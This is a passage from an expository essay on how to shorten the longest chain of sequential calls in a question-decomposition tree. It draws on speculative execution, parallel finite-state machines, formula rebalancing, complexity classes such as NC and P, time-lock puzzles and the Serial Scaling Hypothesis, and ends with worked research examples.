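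The addition experiment comes closer, but addition also has a shortcut. Computer chips commonly compute the carries for groups of digits in parallel, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the logarithm of the number of digits. A model that adds 29-digit numbers directly could be using a similar method rather than fitting 29 successive steps into one pass.

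## How to reorganise a tree so that its longest chain is shorter

The tenant's boiler repair took seven calls, each waiting for the one before. Several methods can shorten a chain like this, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work.

### Sending independent questions together

The longest chain gets shorter, with no calls added to the tree, if each asker sends in one round all the questions she can already write. In the earlier tree with five levels of delegation, this cut the chain from 111,111 calls to six, which is possible only if the questions are independent.

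An asker who sends all her questions at once cannot stop early. Suppose a fault has ten equally likely causes and each takes one call to check. If she checks them in turn, she finds the cause after 5.5 calls on average. If she sends all ten questions together, she always makes ten calls but has the answer after one step. Two rounds of five take 7.5 calls and 1.5 steps on average.

She also gives up context, because nobody in the round can use what the others find. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a system in which a model gives each assistant a goal, selected background material, a set of tools and a budget. The assistant returns nothing until it submits its result, often after dozens of steps. If several such assistants ran side by side and one discovered early on that the plan rested on a mistake, the others would keep working from that mistake. They might also fill gaps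 in their instructions differently, so that one includes labour in the price of a repair and another leaves it out. The asker then needs a second round to reconcile the answers, which adds back the step she had saved.

Developers can train a model to delegate in parallel. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with a reward that combined the quality of the result with separate terms for parallel work and for finishing sub-tasks, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*. The term for parallel work alone could reward launching unnecessary assistants, so the company's count of critical steps matters.

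### Asking likely follow-ups early

Batching doesn't shorten the chain in the boiler example, because every question depends on an earlier answer. But fans often fail, so the tenant could ask friend B to find out who could replace one while friend A is still diagnosing the fault. If the fan is the problem, running the two branches in parallel cuts the chain from seven calls to four. She wastes B's three calls if the fault is in the pump, but she loses no time.

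Computer processors have long used this trick, which engineers call speculative execution. *Speculative Actions* (Ye, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025) applied it to AI agents, models that carry out tasks through a series of actions such as searches. While a slow model or an outside service works on the current step, a faster model guesses the result, and the system starts the next step from that guess. When the true result arrives, the system keeps the early work if the guess was right and discards it otherwise. In chess, for example, one player can analyse replies to the opponent's most likely moves before the opponent has chosen. In the paper's tests, up to 55% of guesses were right, and waiting time fell by up to 20%.

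The basic method guesses only one step ahead, so even perfect guesses would only let the calls run in pairs, which halves the waiting time. If all calls take equally long, guessing takes no time and a guess is right with probability *p*, the time falls to 1/(1 + *p*) of the original. At 55% accuracy, a chain of 64 calls would take as long as about 41. Guessing further ahead has a limited benefit because the early work is useful only up to the first wrong guess. At the same accuracy, with no limit on how far ahead it guesses, the method would still take as long as about 29 calls.

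Making several guesses per step improves the odds. If each guess independently has a 20% chance of being right, three guesses have a 49% chance of including the right one. But making three guesses at each of the next four steps requires 120 early calls, at most four of which can be useful.

In *Speculate with Memory*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured how often a small model guessed correctly on six sets of tasks, including web browsing and customer service. A single guess was right between 12.5% and 20.5% of the time, depending on the tasks. Giving the model a memory of earlier tasks raised this to between 17.4% and 40%, with the largest gain on simulated household chores, where the same sequences often recur.

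In that study, a guess counted only if it matched exactly. The system could start an action early only if the action changed nothing, because it could not undo an action such as placing an order. Questions in a decomposition tree are usually harmless to ask early, but their wording varies much more than that of search commands, so the asker would have to judge whether her guessed question is close enough to the one she would now write.

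Guessing at any fixed accuracy shortens a long chain only by a constant factor. To do better, an asker has to prepare for every answer the earlier call might return.

### Splitting a chain in the middle

Friend A can ask for the manual page that lists every error code without waiting to learn which one the boiler is showing. Once he knows the code, he can look up its meaning on that page.

*Data-Parallel Finite-State Machines* (Mytkowicz, Musuvathi and Schulte, 2014) uses the same idea to speed up finite-state machines, which are programs that read a text one symbol at a time and remember only which of a fixed number of states they are in. The method cuts the text in two and starts on both halves at once. Because the machine's state at the cut is not yet known, the method runs the second half from every possible state. When the first half is done, it keeps the run that began in the state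 in which the first half ended.

One of their examples finds comments in program code, where `/*` opens a comment and `*/` closes it. The machine has four states, and each symbol has a table showing where it leads from each state:

| State before | After `*` | After `/` | After `*/` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside a comment | Outside | Just after a slash | Just after a slash |
| Just after a slash | Inside | Just after a slash | Inside |
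| Inside a comment | Just after a star | Inside | Outside |
| Inside, just after a star | Just after a star | Outside | Outside |

The last column shows where `/` leads from each entry in the `*` column. This lets us combine two steps into one table without knowing which state the machine is in.

A chain of 64 calls in which every message has one of eight possible values can be shortened by first working out what each step would return for each possible input. This takes 64 × 8 = 512 calls, which can all run at once because none depends on another. The eight answers for each step form a table. Next, 32 calls combine neighbouring tables in pairs, as in the comment example, so that each new table covers two steps. Another 16 calls produce tables that cover four steps, and after six levels of combining, a single table covers all 64. The longest chain falls from 64 calls to seven, one to build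 the first tables and six to combine them. The total number of calls rises from 64 to 575.

We can also shorten the chain less and keep the total smaller by cutting the chain into a few longer pieces, running each piece from all eight possible inputs, and combining only the results. The first piece needs just one run because we know its input. The same saving lowers the full method's total from 575 to 568.

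| Pieces | Most calls running at once | Total calls | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 9 | 289 | 33 |
| 4 | 25 | 403 | 18 |
| 8 | 57 | 463 | 11 |
| 16 | 121 | 499 | 8 |
| 64 | 505 | 568 | 7 |

Using 16 pieces gives a chain almost as short as using 64 does, with about a quarter of the workers. With only eight workers, the full method would be a mistake because the 512 questions alone would take 64 steps, as long as the original chain.

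Running a machine from every state can multiply the work by the number of states, but Mytkowicz and colleagues found that the increase is often smaller, because different starting states frequently lead to the same later state and one run can then serve for all of them. Most of the machines they examined narrowed to 16 or fewer distinct states, although they rarely narrowed to one. With further optimisations, their program ran up to 21 times as fast on eight processor cores as a standard program did on one. A decomposition tree could benefit in the same way if, say, eight possible diagnoses led to only two different repairs.

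### How message size sets the price

Eight possible values can be encoded in three bits. If the messages in the chain of 64 had 20 bits, each step would have 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the first round alone would need about 67 million calls. Each additional bit doubles the number of calls. A 100-character note using only the 26 letters and spaces has about 10^143 possible values, so asking about all of them is impossible.

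The size of the message between two steps therefore determines how much work it takes to run them in parallel. Using pointers doesn't reduce that work if the next worker opens them, because everything she reads that could change her answer counts towards the message's size. The best place to cut a chain is where little information passes between steps. Even when workers hand on pages of notes, there may be a point where everything later depends on a single yes or no.

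An asker can create such a point by insisting on short answers, but she may lose information she needs. For example, a helper who can reply only "fan", "pump" or "valve" cannot mention that the casing is also leaking.

Sometimes a short rule can replace the table. Suppose each of the 64 steps adds a year's interest to a savings balance and then adds that year's deposit. The balance could be any number, but each step turns a balance *x* into *ax* + *b*, so two numbers describe the step completely. Two steps in a row have the same form:

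*a*₂(*a*₁*x* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*a*₁*a*₂)*x* + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂).

Now 64 calls can supply the rules and 63 more can combine them, again with a longest chain of seven. When we know nothing about a step except its answers, the extra work depends on message size. If we know more, it depends on how briefly we can describe what the step would do with any input. Such a brief description is hard to imagine for a step in which someone reads a page of notes and decides what to try next.

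### Rebalancing a whole tree

These methods also work on lopsided trees. The simplest case is a Boolean formula, a tree in which every message is either true or false and every call performs a logical operation such as AND or OR. Philip Spira proved in 1971 that a formula never has to be much deeper than the logarithm of its size. In the version that Beame and Biswal (2008), in *Formula Size, Circuit Depth, and Parallel Complexity Classes*, prove, any formula with *L* inputs has an equivalent formula at most

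1 + 2 log_{3/2} *L*

levels deep. A formula with a million inputs can be 999,999 levels deep, but an equivalent one needs at most 69.

To see why, start at the top and keep moving into the larger branch until you reach a branch, G, with no more than two-thirds of the inputs. G must contain at least a third of them, because it is the larger half of a branch that had more than two-thirds. Now make two copies of the rest of the formula, F₁ for the case where G is true and F₀ for the case where it is false. The original formula is equivalent to

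(G AND F₁) OR (NOT G AND F₀).

The three parts can run at the same time, each has at most two-thirds of the inputs, and joining them takes two levels. Repeating the procedure inside each part gives the bound.

Copying makes the tree larger, but *Size-Depth Tradeoff for Boolean Formulae* (Bonet and Buss, 1994) shows that the increase can be modest. For any fixed α above 1, a formula of size *n* has an equivalent of logarithmic depth whose size grows no faster than *n*^α. The construction relies on one-bit messages, because two copies of the rest of the tree then cover everything G could return. With 20-bit messages, each split would need over a million copies.

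For arithmetic, a short rule can again replace the copies. In the paper that contains the scheduling bound for a limited number of workers, Brent, in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions*, considered expressions with *n* inputs that use addition, multiplication and division, nested to any depth. He proved that *p* processors can evaluate such an expression in at most

4 log₂ *n* + 10(*n* − 1)/*p*

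steps. For a million inputs and unlimited processors, that is fewer than 80 steps. The total number of operations stays below about ten per input.

Brent's proof replaces a large part of the expression with an unknown *x*. If *x* appears only once, the whole expression has the form (A*x* + B)/(C*x* + D), so some processors can work out A, B, C and D while others work out *x*. With well-chosen cuts, each piece has at most about half the inputs, and each halving adds four steps.

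This assumes that an operation takes one step however long the numbers are, and that moving data takes no time. It also assumes exact arithmetic. If the calculation includes division, rearranging it can magnify rounding errors, and Brent left open whether a reliable method could be equally fast.

In both proofs, the choice of where to cut depends on the whole tree. *Parallel Tree Contraction and Its Application* (Miller and Reif, 1985) gives a method that needs only local changes. Its RAKE operation removes all the leaves at once, after each has passed its value to its parent. On a long, thin tree, RAKE alone would take almost as many steps as there are nodes. A second operation, COMPRESS, therefore merges neighbouring pairs of nodes wherever there is a stretch of nodes with only one child each, which halves the length of the stretch.

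If RAKE and COMPRESS run together, a tree with *n* nodes shrinks to its root after at most log_{5/4} *n* repetitions, rounded up. For a million nodes, that is 62 repetitions. The proof divides the nodes into two groups and shows that RAKE removes at least a fifth of one group while COMPRESS removes at least half of the other.

Merging two nodes requires a compact description of what each would do with its missing input. For addition and multiplication, that description is the rule *ax* + *b* from the savings example. In a decomposition tree, a worker who has all her answers except one would similarly have to state what she would conclude for every value the missing answer could take.

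These theorems also assume that we know the tree's shape beforehand and are missing only the values. In a decomposition tree, an answer may determine which questions come next. The asker would then have to write out the follow-up questions for each possible answer, with each set starting its own branch. The tree's total size could become very large even if every answer were a single word.

### Trying every midpoint

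In 1970, Walter Savitch found a way to split a chain using only yes-or-no answers. Suppose we want to know whether a process can get from state *x* to state *y* in at most 64 steps. It can if, for some midpoint *z*, it can get from *x* to *z* in at most 32 steps and from *z* to *y* in at most 32 more. We can ask both questions for every possible *z* and split them the same way until each question concerns a single step.

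Savitch, who wanted to save memory, proved that if a machine allowed to make lucky guesses can solve a problem with *s* bits of memory, an ordinary machine can solve it with a number of bits proportional to *s*², as long as *s* is at least the logarithm of the input's length. The ordinary machine tries possible midpoints of the computation one at a time. This can take a very long time, but the machine has to remember only a few states at each level of the recursion. Enough workers could try all the midpoints in one round, and the longest chain would then grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

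The difficulty is the number of workers, because states of *s* bits have up to 2^*s* possible midpoints. To check whether the chain of 64 calls with eight possible messages ends in one particular message, each asker asks 16 questions, two for each midpoint, through six levels. That makes 16.8 million calls at the bottom, compared with 512 for the table method. The longest chain is seven calls with either method.

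Most of those calls are repeats, since there are only 4,096 distinct questions about single steps. The table method avoids the repetition by sending 24 bits per table instead of one bit per answer. Beame and Biswal use the same shortcut to find which points in a network can reach each other. They start from a grid that records every direct link and repeatedly combine it with itself, which doubles the distance covered each time, as squaring did for the permutation puzzle.

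### Checking proposed answers all at once

Trying every midpoint is unnecessary if someone can suggest the right one. Suppose the tenant's neighbour had the same fault last winter and remembers the error code, what it meant, which shop stocked the fan and which fitter could collect it. The tenant can have all four claims checked at the same time. The chain is then three calls long, counting the question to the neighbour.

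In the chain of 64, a supplier would write down every intermediate message. For each step, one checker carries out the step on the claimed input and compares the result with the claimed output. If all 64 checks succeed, the final answer must be right, because each step starts from a message that the previous check confirmed. The checks can all run at once. Unlike the table method, this method needs only 64 checks whether the messages have three bits or fill a page.

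But the supplier still has to find the messages. If she runs the chain to find them, the first answer arrives no sooner, although other people can then audit her work quickly. Saving time requires a faster source of proposals, such as a smaller model or a record of a similar case. Speculative decoding, one of the methods that inspired Ye and colleagues, speeds up language models this way. A small model proposes several tokens in a row, and the large model checks them in a batch and keeps the correct ones.

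A fast supplier doesn't have to get everything right. If each proposed message has a 90% chance of being correct, given a correct message before it, all 64 are correct only about once in 850 attempts. But the checks confirm everything before the first false claim, and the checker who finds that claim also has the correct message, so the supplier can continue from there. She then needs about seven attempts on average, far fewer than 64 steps, if she can propose all the remaining messages in one call.

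Without a supplier, a circuit again has to search for the intermediate states. Williams, in *Parallelizing Time With Polynomial Circuits*, studied how far circuits can shorten an arbitrary computation by guessing a record of it and checking the parts. A circuit that tries every possible intermediate state of *s* bits needs a number of gates exponential in *s*. If the circuit's size may grow only as a fixed power of the running time *t*, his method reduces the depth to the order of *t*/log *t*. For a million steps, this makes the depth about 20 times smaller, ignoring constant factors. Reducing the depth to a much smaller number *d* takes a number of gates exponential in *t*/*d*.

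The checkers also have to be reliable. One false link that gets through can make the final answer wrong, even if the other 63 are sound. Checkers can also be too strict. If each one wrongly rejects 2% of true claims, a correct chain of 64 links will raise at least one false alarm 73% of the time.

Some claims can't be verified by checking their parts separately. If a supplier claims to have found the shortest route through a network, different people can confirm each link of the route, but none of them can tell whether a shorter route exists, so every check can succeed even if the claim is false.

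Extra information from the supplier can fix this. Suppose she gives every point in the network a number, with 0 for the start and 6 for the destination. If no link raises the number by more than one, every route from start to destination must have at least six links. Each link needs its own check, and the checks can all run at once. A research team's claim to have tried every promising approach is much harder to split into separate checks like this, because someone would first have to list the approaches the team never thought of.

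## When the longest chain cannot be shortened

In principle, enough workers can shorten almost any chain, but the table method needs impractically many workers once the messages are longer than a few words. Computer scientists call a problem inherently sequential when they know of no short chain that solves it with a practical number of workers. Complexity theory, the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, makes this idea precise.

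### Problems that a large team can finish quickly

P is the class of problems that one computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. NC is the class of problems that a team of computers can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of log *n*. The team can grow with the input, but no faster than a fixed power of *n*. For an input of a million symbols, log₂ *n* is about 20, so a team might need 20 steps, or 20² = 400. Adding a list of numbers is in NC because the team can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on.

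Every problem in NC is also in P, since one computer can do all the parallel work one step at a time. Most computer scientists believe that P also contains problems outside NC, but nobody has proved it.

P-complete problems are the most likely to need a long chain. A problem in P is P-complete if a fast parallel computation can translate every other problem in P into it. A short chain for one P-complete problem would therefore give a short chain for every problem in P. The lecture notes *Parallel complexity theory* state this result as NC = P if any P-complete problem is in NC. *Limits to Parallel Computation* (Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo, 1995) describes P-complete problems as ones for which algorithm designers have looked for highly parallel solutions without finding any.

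The standard example is the circuit value problem, in which you are given a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates and its inputs, and have to find its output. Spira showed how to rebalance Boolean formulas, but in a circuit, several later gates can use the same gate's result. Suppose a circuit has 1,000 gates and each takes its inputs from the two gates before it. Writing it out as a formula repeats gates just as the Fibonacci tree repeated questions, so the formula has about 10^209 inputs. Rebalancing that formula guarantees a depth of nearly 2,400 levels, which is worse than the circuit's original 1,000.

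Even a proof that NC ≠ P would leave room for large savings. It would rule out chains as short as a power of log *n* for P-complete problems, but a chain of a million steps might still shrink to a thousand, its square root. The proof would also apply only to a problem's hardest cases as the inputs grow, so it would not show how far the longest chain in a particular tree can be shortened.

### What a shorter chain costs

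The circuits that Williams built by guessing and checking put a price on partial shortening. For a computation of *t* steps, they have depth O(*d*) and size

*t*^O(1) × 2^O(*t*/*d*),

where O(…) hides constant factors. The first part is a fixed power of the running time. The second depends on *t*/*d*, the factor by which the chain shrinks. Here are the prices for a million steps if we set the hidden constants to 1:

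| Chain shrinks by a factor of | Depth that remains | Second part of the size |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50,000 | 1 million |
| 40 | 25,000 | 1 trillion |
| 80 | 12,500 | 10^24 |

The first row shows the saving of about log *t* that polynomial size allows. Beyond that, doubling the factor squares the second part of the size. The formula holds for *d* between roughly *t*^(2/3) and *t*/log *t*, or from about 11,500 to 50,000 in this example. If every gate may take any number of inputs, the lower limit falls to about √*t*, or 1,000, but the second part of the size is about 10^300 at that limit.

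The factor of log *t* comes from guessing many steps at once. A block of 20 yes-or-no choices has about a million possible versions, few enough for the circuit to try them all. The guesses don't have to include the computer's whole memory, because whenever a guessed block has the computer reading a symbol, a separate check compares that symbol with the one the computer last wrote in the same place.

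The circuit needs an OR gate with a million inputs to combine the results of the guesses. Doing this with two-input gates would take 20 levels, which would cancel the saving. Williams left open whether circuits with only small gates could do nearly as well. In a decomposition tree, the asker could tell her million helpers to reply only if their guess passes every check, so she would not have to read a million answers.

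The larger difficulty for a decomposition tree is that a person's 15-minute call involves a great many of Williams's steps, each of which handles a few symbols. Guessing 20 calls ahead would mean guessing 20 notes, so the saving doesn't apply to calls.

These amounts of computation are also for only one method, and Williams did not prove that every method needs as much. If NC turned out to equal P, every problem in P would have a method that needs far less.

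### A puzzle built on a long chain

Some cryptographers rely on a chain being impossible to shorten. In 1996, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which keep a message secret until someone has done a chosen amount of sequential work. The puzzle's maker multiplies two large secret primes and publishes the product, *n*. The solver starts with a number such as 2, squares it, and divides by *n* to get a remainder. She then does the same to the remainder, and continues until she has done *t* squarings. The last remainder unlocks the message.

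With *n* = 77 and ten squarings, the solver gets 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The maker has a faster method because she knows that 77 = 7 × 11. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2^10 = 1,024. Euler's theorem lets her replace this exponent with its remainder after division by (7 − 1)(11 − 1) = 60, which is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. For an *n* of about 600 digits and a trillion squarings, her method takes only a few thousand multiplications. The remainders in the small example repeat every four squarings, but with large, well-chosen primes the cycle is far too long to help the solver.

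The puzzle's security assumption is that a solver who doesn't know the primes cannot finish in far fewer than *t* successive squarings, even with a very large but feasible number of processors. Nobody has proved this, and a proof that NC ≠ P wouldn't be enough, because nobody has shown that repeated squaring is P-complete. The assumption would fail if someone found a fast way to factor *n*.

The assumption is about the number of steps, and each step can still get faster. In 1999, Rivest published a puzzle of about 80 trillion squarings that he thought would take 35 years. Bernard Fabrot, a programmer, solved it in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing. He did all the squarings, but each took much less time than Rivest had expected.

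A short rule shortens the chain only if it is also quick to apply. In the savings example, 64 years of interest and deposits reduce to one rule, *ax* + *b*, which takes one multiplication and one addition to apply. Repeated squaring also reduces to a short rule, since 64 squarings raise *x* to the power 2^64, but applying that rule still takes 64 squarings.

If the maker publishes all the intermediate remainders, though, people can check every squaring at once.

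### The Serial Scaling Hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to machine learning. It argues that for many important problems, including reasoning, decision making and modelling systems that change over time, "increasing parallel computation alone is insufficient", and progress requires more sequential steps.

Liu and colleagues define parallel problems using circuits with majority gates as well as AND, OR and NOT gates. A problem is parallel if it can be solved by circuits of polynomial width whose depth grows only as a power of log *n*. Otherwise it is inherently serial. The parallel problems are exactly those in NC, which they call TC. They hypothesise that four kinds of problem are inherently serial: predicting cellular automata, predicting the motion of many bodies, making sequences of decisions, and answering mathematical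 questions. The evidence is much stronger for some of these than for others.

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all update together according to their neighbours' states. In Rule 110, each cell is on or off, and eight rules set its next state based on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Researchers have proved that Rule 110 can carry out any computation and that predicting many cellular automata is P-complete. If NC ≠ P, predicting these automata is inherently serial.

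Other automata have shortcuts. In Rule 90, a cell is on if exactly one of its two neighbours was on at the previous step. After 64 steps, a cell is on if exactly one of the two cells 64 places away was on at the start, so one comparison replaces 64 rounds of updates.

The claim about moving bodies also rests on earlier proofs. Fredkin and Toffoli showed in 1982 that billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can imitate any computer. A method that predicts every arrangement of balls would therefore have to predict the ones that act as computers. This has little bearing on an ordinary game of billiards, in which nobody has arranged the balls to compute anything.

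Liu and colleagues prove a new theorem about decisions, but only for environments they constructed around a circuit problem already known to be P-complete. They extend the claim to everyday decisions by analogy.

The argument about mathematical questions is the weakest. Liu and colleagues note that a school word problem can be drawn as a graph of quantities that depend on one another, which resembles an arithmetic version of the circuit value problem. But adding up a shopping bill can also be drawn as a circuit, and it has a short chain. Proving that a kind of question is P-complete requires showing that every problem in P can be rewritten as a question of that kind. Someone could probably write enormous word problems that encode any circuit, but this would be little evidence about the short ones that schools set.

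The same objection applies to their rule of thumb that a problem is probably serial if its steps form a long line in which each depends on the one before. The savings balance fits this description, but its chain of 64 steps can be shortened to seven.

They also cite experiments in which language models, given the same number of tokens, did better on mathematics by writing longer chains of reasoning than by answering several times and taking a majority vote. This is good evidence that voting is a poor substitute for longer reasoning. However, voting repeats the whole question instead of splitting it, so the experiments don't measure how well a parallel decomposition would do.

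*Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) presents another result as consistent with the hypothesis. When a Gemini model found a correct plan, it used about 47 tokens of reasoning for each step in the shortest possible plan. This suggests that the model worked through the plans step by step. But a model that added a list one number at a time would show a steady rate too, even though computing the sum doesn't require a long chain.

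### Easy cases, approximate answers and long training

Liu and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. Their conclusions depend on the unproved assumption that NC ≠ P and apply to the hardest cases of each problem. A parallel method might handle most of the cases that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer.

Approximation doesn't always help, however. The circuit problem behind their theorem is to find the depth of the deepest gate whose output is true, and it remains P-complete even if the answer only has to be within a fixed factor of the correct one. They point out that approximating linear programming is also P-complete. The simplex algorithm, which lends itself to workers passing a single table down a line, solves linear programming problems.

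They mention another way around their theorem that matters for distillation. A problem counts as parallel only if its shallow circuit is easy to construct. A long, sequential training process might find a shallow circuit that no quick procedure could construct. The sequential work would then happen once, during training, instead of every time someone asks a question. Whether such a circuit exists depends on the problem.

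*Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which a chain of numerical steps does shrink. In the systems it covers, each state is a list of numbers calculated from the state before. The methods it analyses guess every state at once, measure how inconsistent each neighbouring pair is, and correct all the guesses together. To correct them, the computer approximates each step by a simple linear rule and combines the rules in pairs, as in the savings example. It then repeats this with the improved guesses.

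The number of repetitions depends on what happens to small errors. A small change to one state grows or shrinks by a factor of about e^λ at each step. When λ is below zero, the system is predictable, and computing the whole sequence of *T* states takes a time that grows at worst as (log *T*)². When λ is above zero, the system is chaotic and the method converges too slowly to be useful. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to these methods, describes λ = 0 as the boundary between the two.

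When errors fade along a chain, a simpler trick is to skip most of the steps. Suppose a chain has 1,000 steps and each step halves any error in its input. Twenty steps shrink an error to about a millionth of its original size, so we can skip the first 980 steps, start the last 20 from a rough guess, and still get very nearly the right answer.

Chaos makes this family of methods fail, but some chaotic systems have other shortcuts. One such system starts with a number between 0 and 1, then repeatedly doubles it and drops the whole part. It is chaotic because errors double at every step. But in binary, each step just removes the first digit after the point, so we can do 64 steps at once by removing 64 digits. It's also unclear how to apply the idea of a small error to written notes, where one wrong word might make no difference or change everything that follows.

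### Perfect chess and other impossibly large trees

For some problems, a long chain is not the main obstacle. A decomposition tree could play perfect chess if each call received a position and asked, in one round, who would win after each legal move. The calls at the bottom would receive finished games. Each call above them would pick the best result for the player to move and pass it up.

The longest chain would have one call for each turn in the longest possible chess game, plus one for the finished position. Under current rules, a game ends in a draw once each player has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. This limits a game to fewer than 9,000 moves by each player, so the chain has fewer than 18,000 calls. At 15 minutes per call, 18,000 calls would take about six months.

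The full tree for chess is too large to work through. In 1950, Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 1,000 ways to play each pair of moves, one by White and one by Black, which gives about 10^120 possible games of 40 pairs. Saving answers to repeated positions would reduce the work enormously, but there are still roughly 10^44 legal positions.

A single worker could in principle search this tree with very little memory. She would follow one line of play to its end, go back a move, try the next option and repeat, remembering only the current line and the best result so far at each position on it. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Any problem solved by a tree is in PSPACE if the tree's nesting depth, the length of its messages and the work in each call all grow no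 faster than such a power.

Conversely, every problem in PSPACE has a decomposition tree of polynomial depth. A computer with *s* bits of memory has at most 2^*s* states, so if it finishes at all, it does so within 2^*s* steps. Savitch's recursion, which tries every midpoint, halves the number of steps at each level, so it needs *s* levels. An asker who can't send a question about every midpoint at once can divide the midpoints between two helpers, who divide them again, and so on, which adds about *s* levels per halving. The tree is then about *s*² levels deep.

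A computation with 100 bits of memory could run for 10^30 steps. This tree would be only about 10,000 levels deep, with a longest chain of about the same length, but it would contain roughly 10^3,000 calls. A computation that uses little memory can therefore always replace a very long chain with a much shorter one, but the tree may be far too large to run.

The hardest problems in PSPACE are inherently serial by Liu and colleagues' definition, because they lie outside NC. They note, however, that the main obstacle for problems outside P is the exponential amount of computation. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. But PSPACE is known to be larger than NC, so P must differ from NC, PSPACE or both.

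### How to test a task

Estimating the total number of calls is useful before looking for a shorter chain. If the total is comparable to the one for chess, a shorter chain won't help, and the task requires a way to skip most of the branches.

If the count is manageable, it helps to measure how much information each step needs from earlier steps. Deleting parts of the notes from a completed chain can show which parts affect the next worker's answer. If a step needs ten bits, a table of its answers for every possible input takes 1,024 calls, which may be feasible for software. Thirty bits would take about a billion. A task with a large state can still have a short chain if its steps combine into a rule that is quick to apply, or if the effects of early steps fade.

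A next step would be to have workers write their next question before they see the answer to the last one, then record how often they would ask the same question after seeing it. If the questions match 90% of the time, guessing far ahead could reduce a chain of 64 calls to about seven, compared with about 58 if they match 10% of the time.

To test whether a chain can be shortened, one can also show someone a proposed halfway state and see if she can judge it without repeating the work that led there. Liu and colleagues use a hard Sudoku to illustrate serial reasoning, because each blank depends on the others. But 27 people can check a proposed completed grid at once, one for each row, column and box. In repeated squaring, a remainder from halfway through looks like any other number, and the solver can't tell whether it is right without doing the squarings before it. Even an easy check is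 useful only if someone can propose good candidates, since a Sudoku with 50 blanks has about 10^48 ways to fill them.

A chain is probably hard to shorten if every step needs a large state, workers can't predict their next questions, and nobody can check a halfway state without much work. Meeting these conditions doesn't prove that the chain can't be shortened, because there may be a shortcut nobody has noticed. For example, all three conditions would hold for the solver of a time-lock puzzle, but the puzzle's maker can skip nearly all the steps.

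If no shortcut turns up, Liu and colleagues suggest asking a coarser or approximate version of the question. Predicting the path of every molecule in a tyre would take an enormous number of steps, but a driver who wants to know the pressure can calculate it in one step from the temperature, the volume and the amount of air.

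## How deep research tasks are

No theorem gives the minimum length of the chain for an ordinary research question, so we have to look at which answers a researcher needs before she can write her next question. Which answers she needs depends on the kind of research she is doing.

Much research gathers and compares existing material. In an online discussion of HCH, one participant imagined a house buyer who sends copies of herself to examine every feature of every neighbourhood. Other copies use the findings to judge each neighbourhood, and a knockout tournament of pairwise comparisons picks the best one. With 6,000 neighbourhoods and 20 features each, this takes 131,999 calls. The longest chain has only 15 calls: one to examine a feature, one to judge the neighbourhood and 13 for the rounds of the tournament. The chain gets longer when the material contains leads, such as a council report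 that mentions a flood survey nobody knew to ask for.

Other research analyses a fixed body of data, such as a book or the records of a finished medical trial. Workers can divide the data from the start, but some steps still depend on earlier ones. A statistician has to remove faulty records before she fits a model, and a reader of chapter nine needs to know from earlier chapters who the characters are.

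In an investigation, each question depends on the answer to the previous one. A doctor tracing an outbreak learns from interviews that most of the patients ate at one restaurant, then from their bills that they ordered the salad, then from the kitchen which farm grew the lettuce. Her chain of questions is at least as long as the number of answers that changed her next question.

### A transit system in 28 questions

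Christiano and colleagues wrote out a longer example, in which someone must compare two designs for a public transit system. People's own judgements of such designs may be far from the best possible, and new data on a system's long-term performance take ten years to arrive.

The outline starts with three questions: which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. It splits usefulness into three questions and cost into four, then splits those seven into 17, but it doesn't split the question about risks. That makes 28 calls and three levels of delegation. If every asker could send all her questions in one round, the longest chain would be four calls.

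The outline doesn't mark which questions have to wait for others. A real analyst would probably have to wait in at least four places:

| Before asking | The analyst needs to know |
|---|---|
| How well each design serves particular passengers | Which groups of passengers the designs affect |
| How many people will use the system | How fast and reliable it will be |
| How this project's costs will differ from those of similar projects | Which projects are similar and what they cost |
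| Whether the city can borrow enough money | How much construction will cost |

With these waits, the usefulness branch has a chain of five calls and the cost branch a chain of six. The two branches run side by side, so the whole comparison has a chain of seven. The analyst could avoid the last wait by asking at the start how much the city could borrow and at what interest rate, which would shorten the chain to six.

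Some questions in the outline each stand for many. For one of them, the worker has to identify what matters most to each group of passengers and assess both designs on it. Suppose there are 20 groups and four considerations for each. If a separate call handles each group and each assessment, the tree grows from 28 calls to 228, but the longest chain grows only from seven calls to eight.

Loops lengthen the chain much more. The number of passengers depends on how fast and reliable the trains are, but crowded trains run late, so reliability also depends on the number of passengers. Transport planners often repeat the two forecasts until the numbers settle. In the 28-call version, three more passes add only 21 calls, but they lengthen the chain from 7 to 18. If the results then lead the planners to change one of the designs, they have to redo much of the comparison.

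The outline could serve its purpose without anyone answering these questions. Christiano and colleagues wanted to show that sub-answers could help with such a decision "at all", and they stressed that the split need not be efficient. The outline is therefore good evidence that a large practical question can divide into many smaller ones within a few levels, but it doesn't show whether 28 short calls would produce a sound decision.

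### Books and scientific papers

Developers have built working trees for research on fixed texts. In 2021, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-3 to summarise small sections of a book, then the summaries, and so on until one summary was left (recounted in Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, *Iterated Decomposition*, 2023). For a book with 100 sections, combined ten at a time, this takes 111 calls on two levels of delegation. The longest chain is three calls if all the sections can be summarised in parallel.

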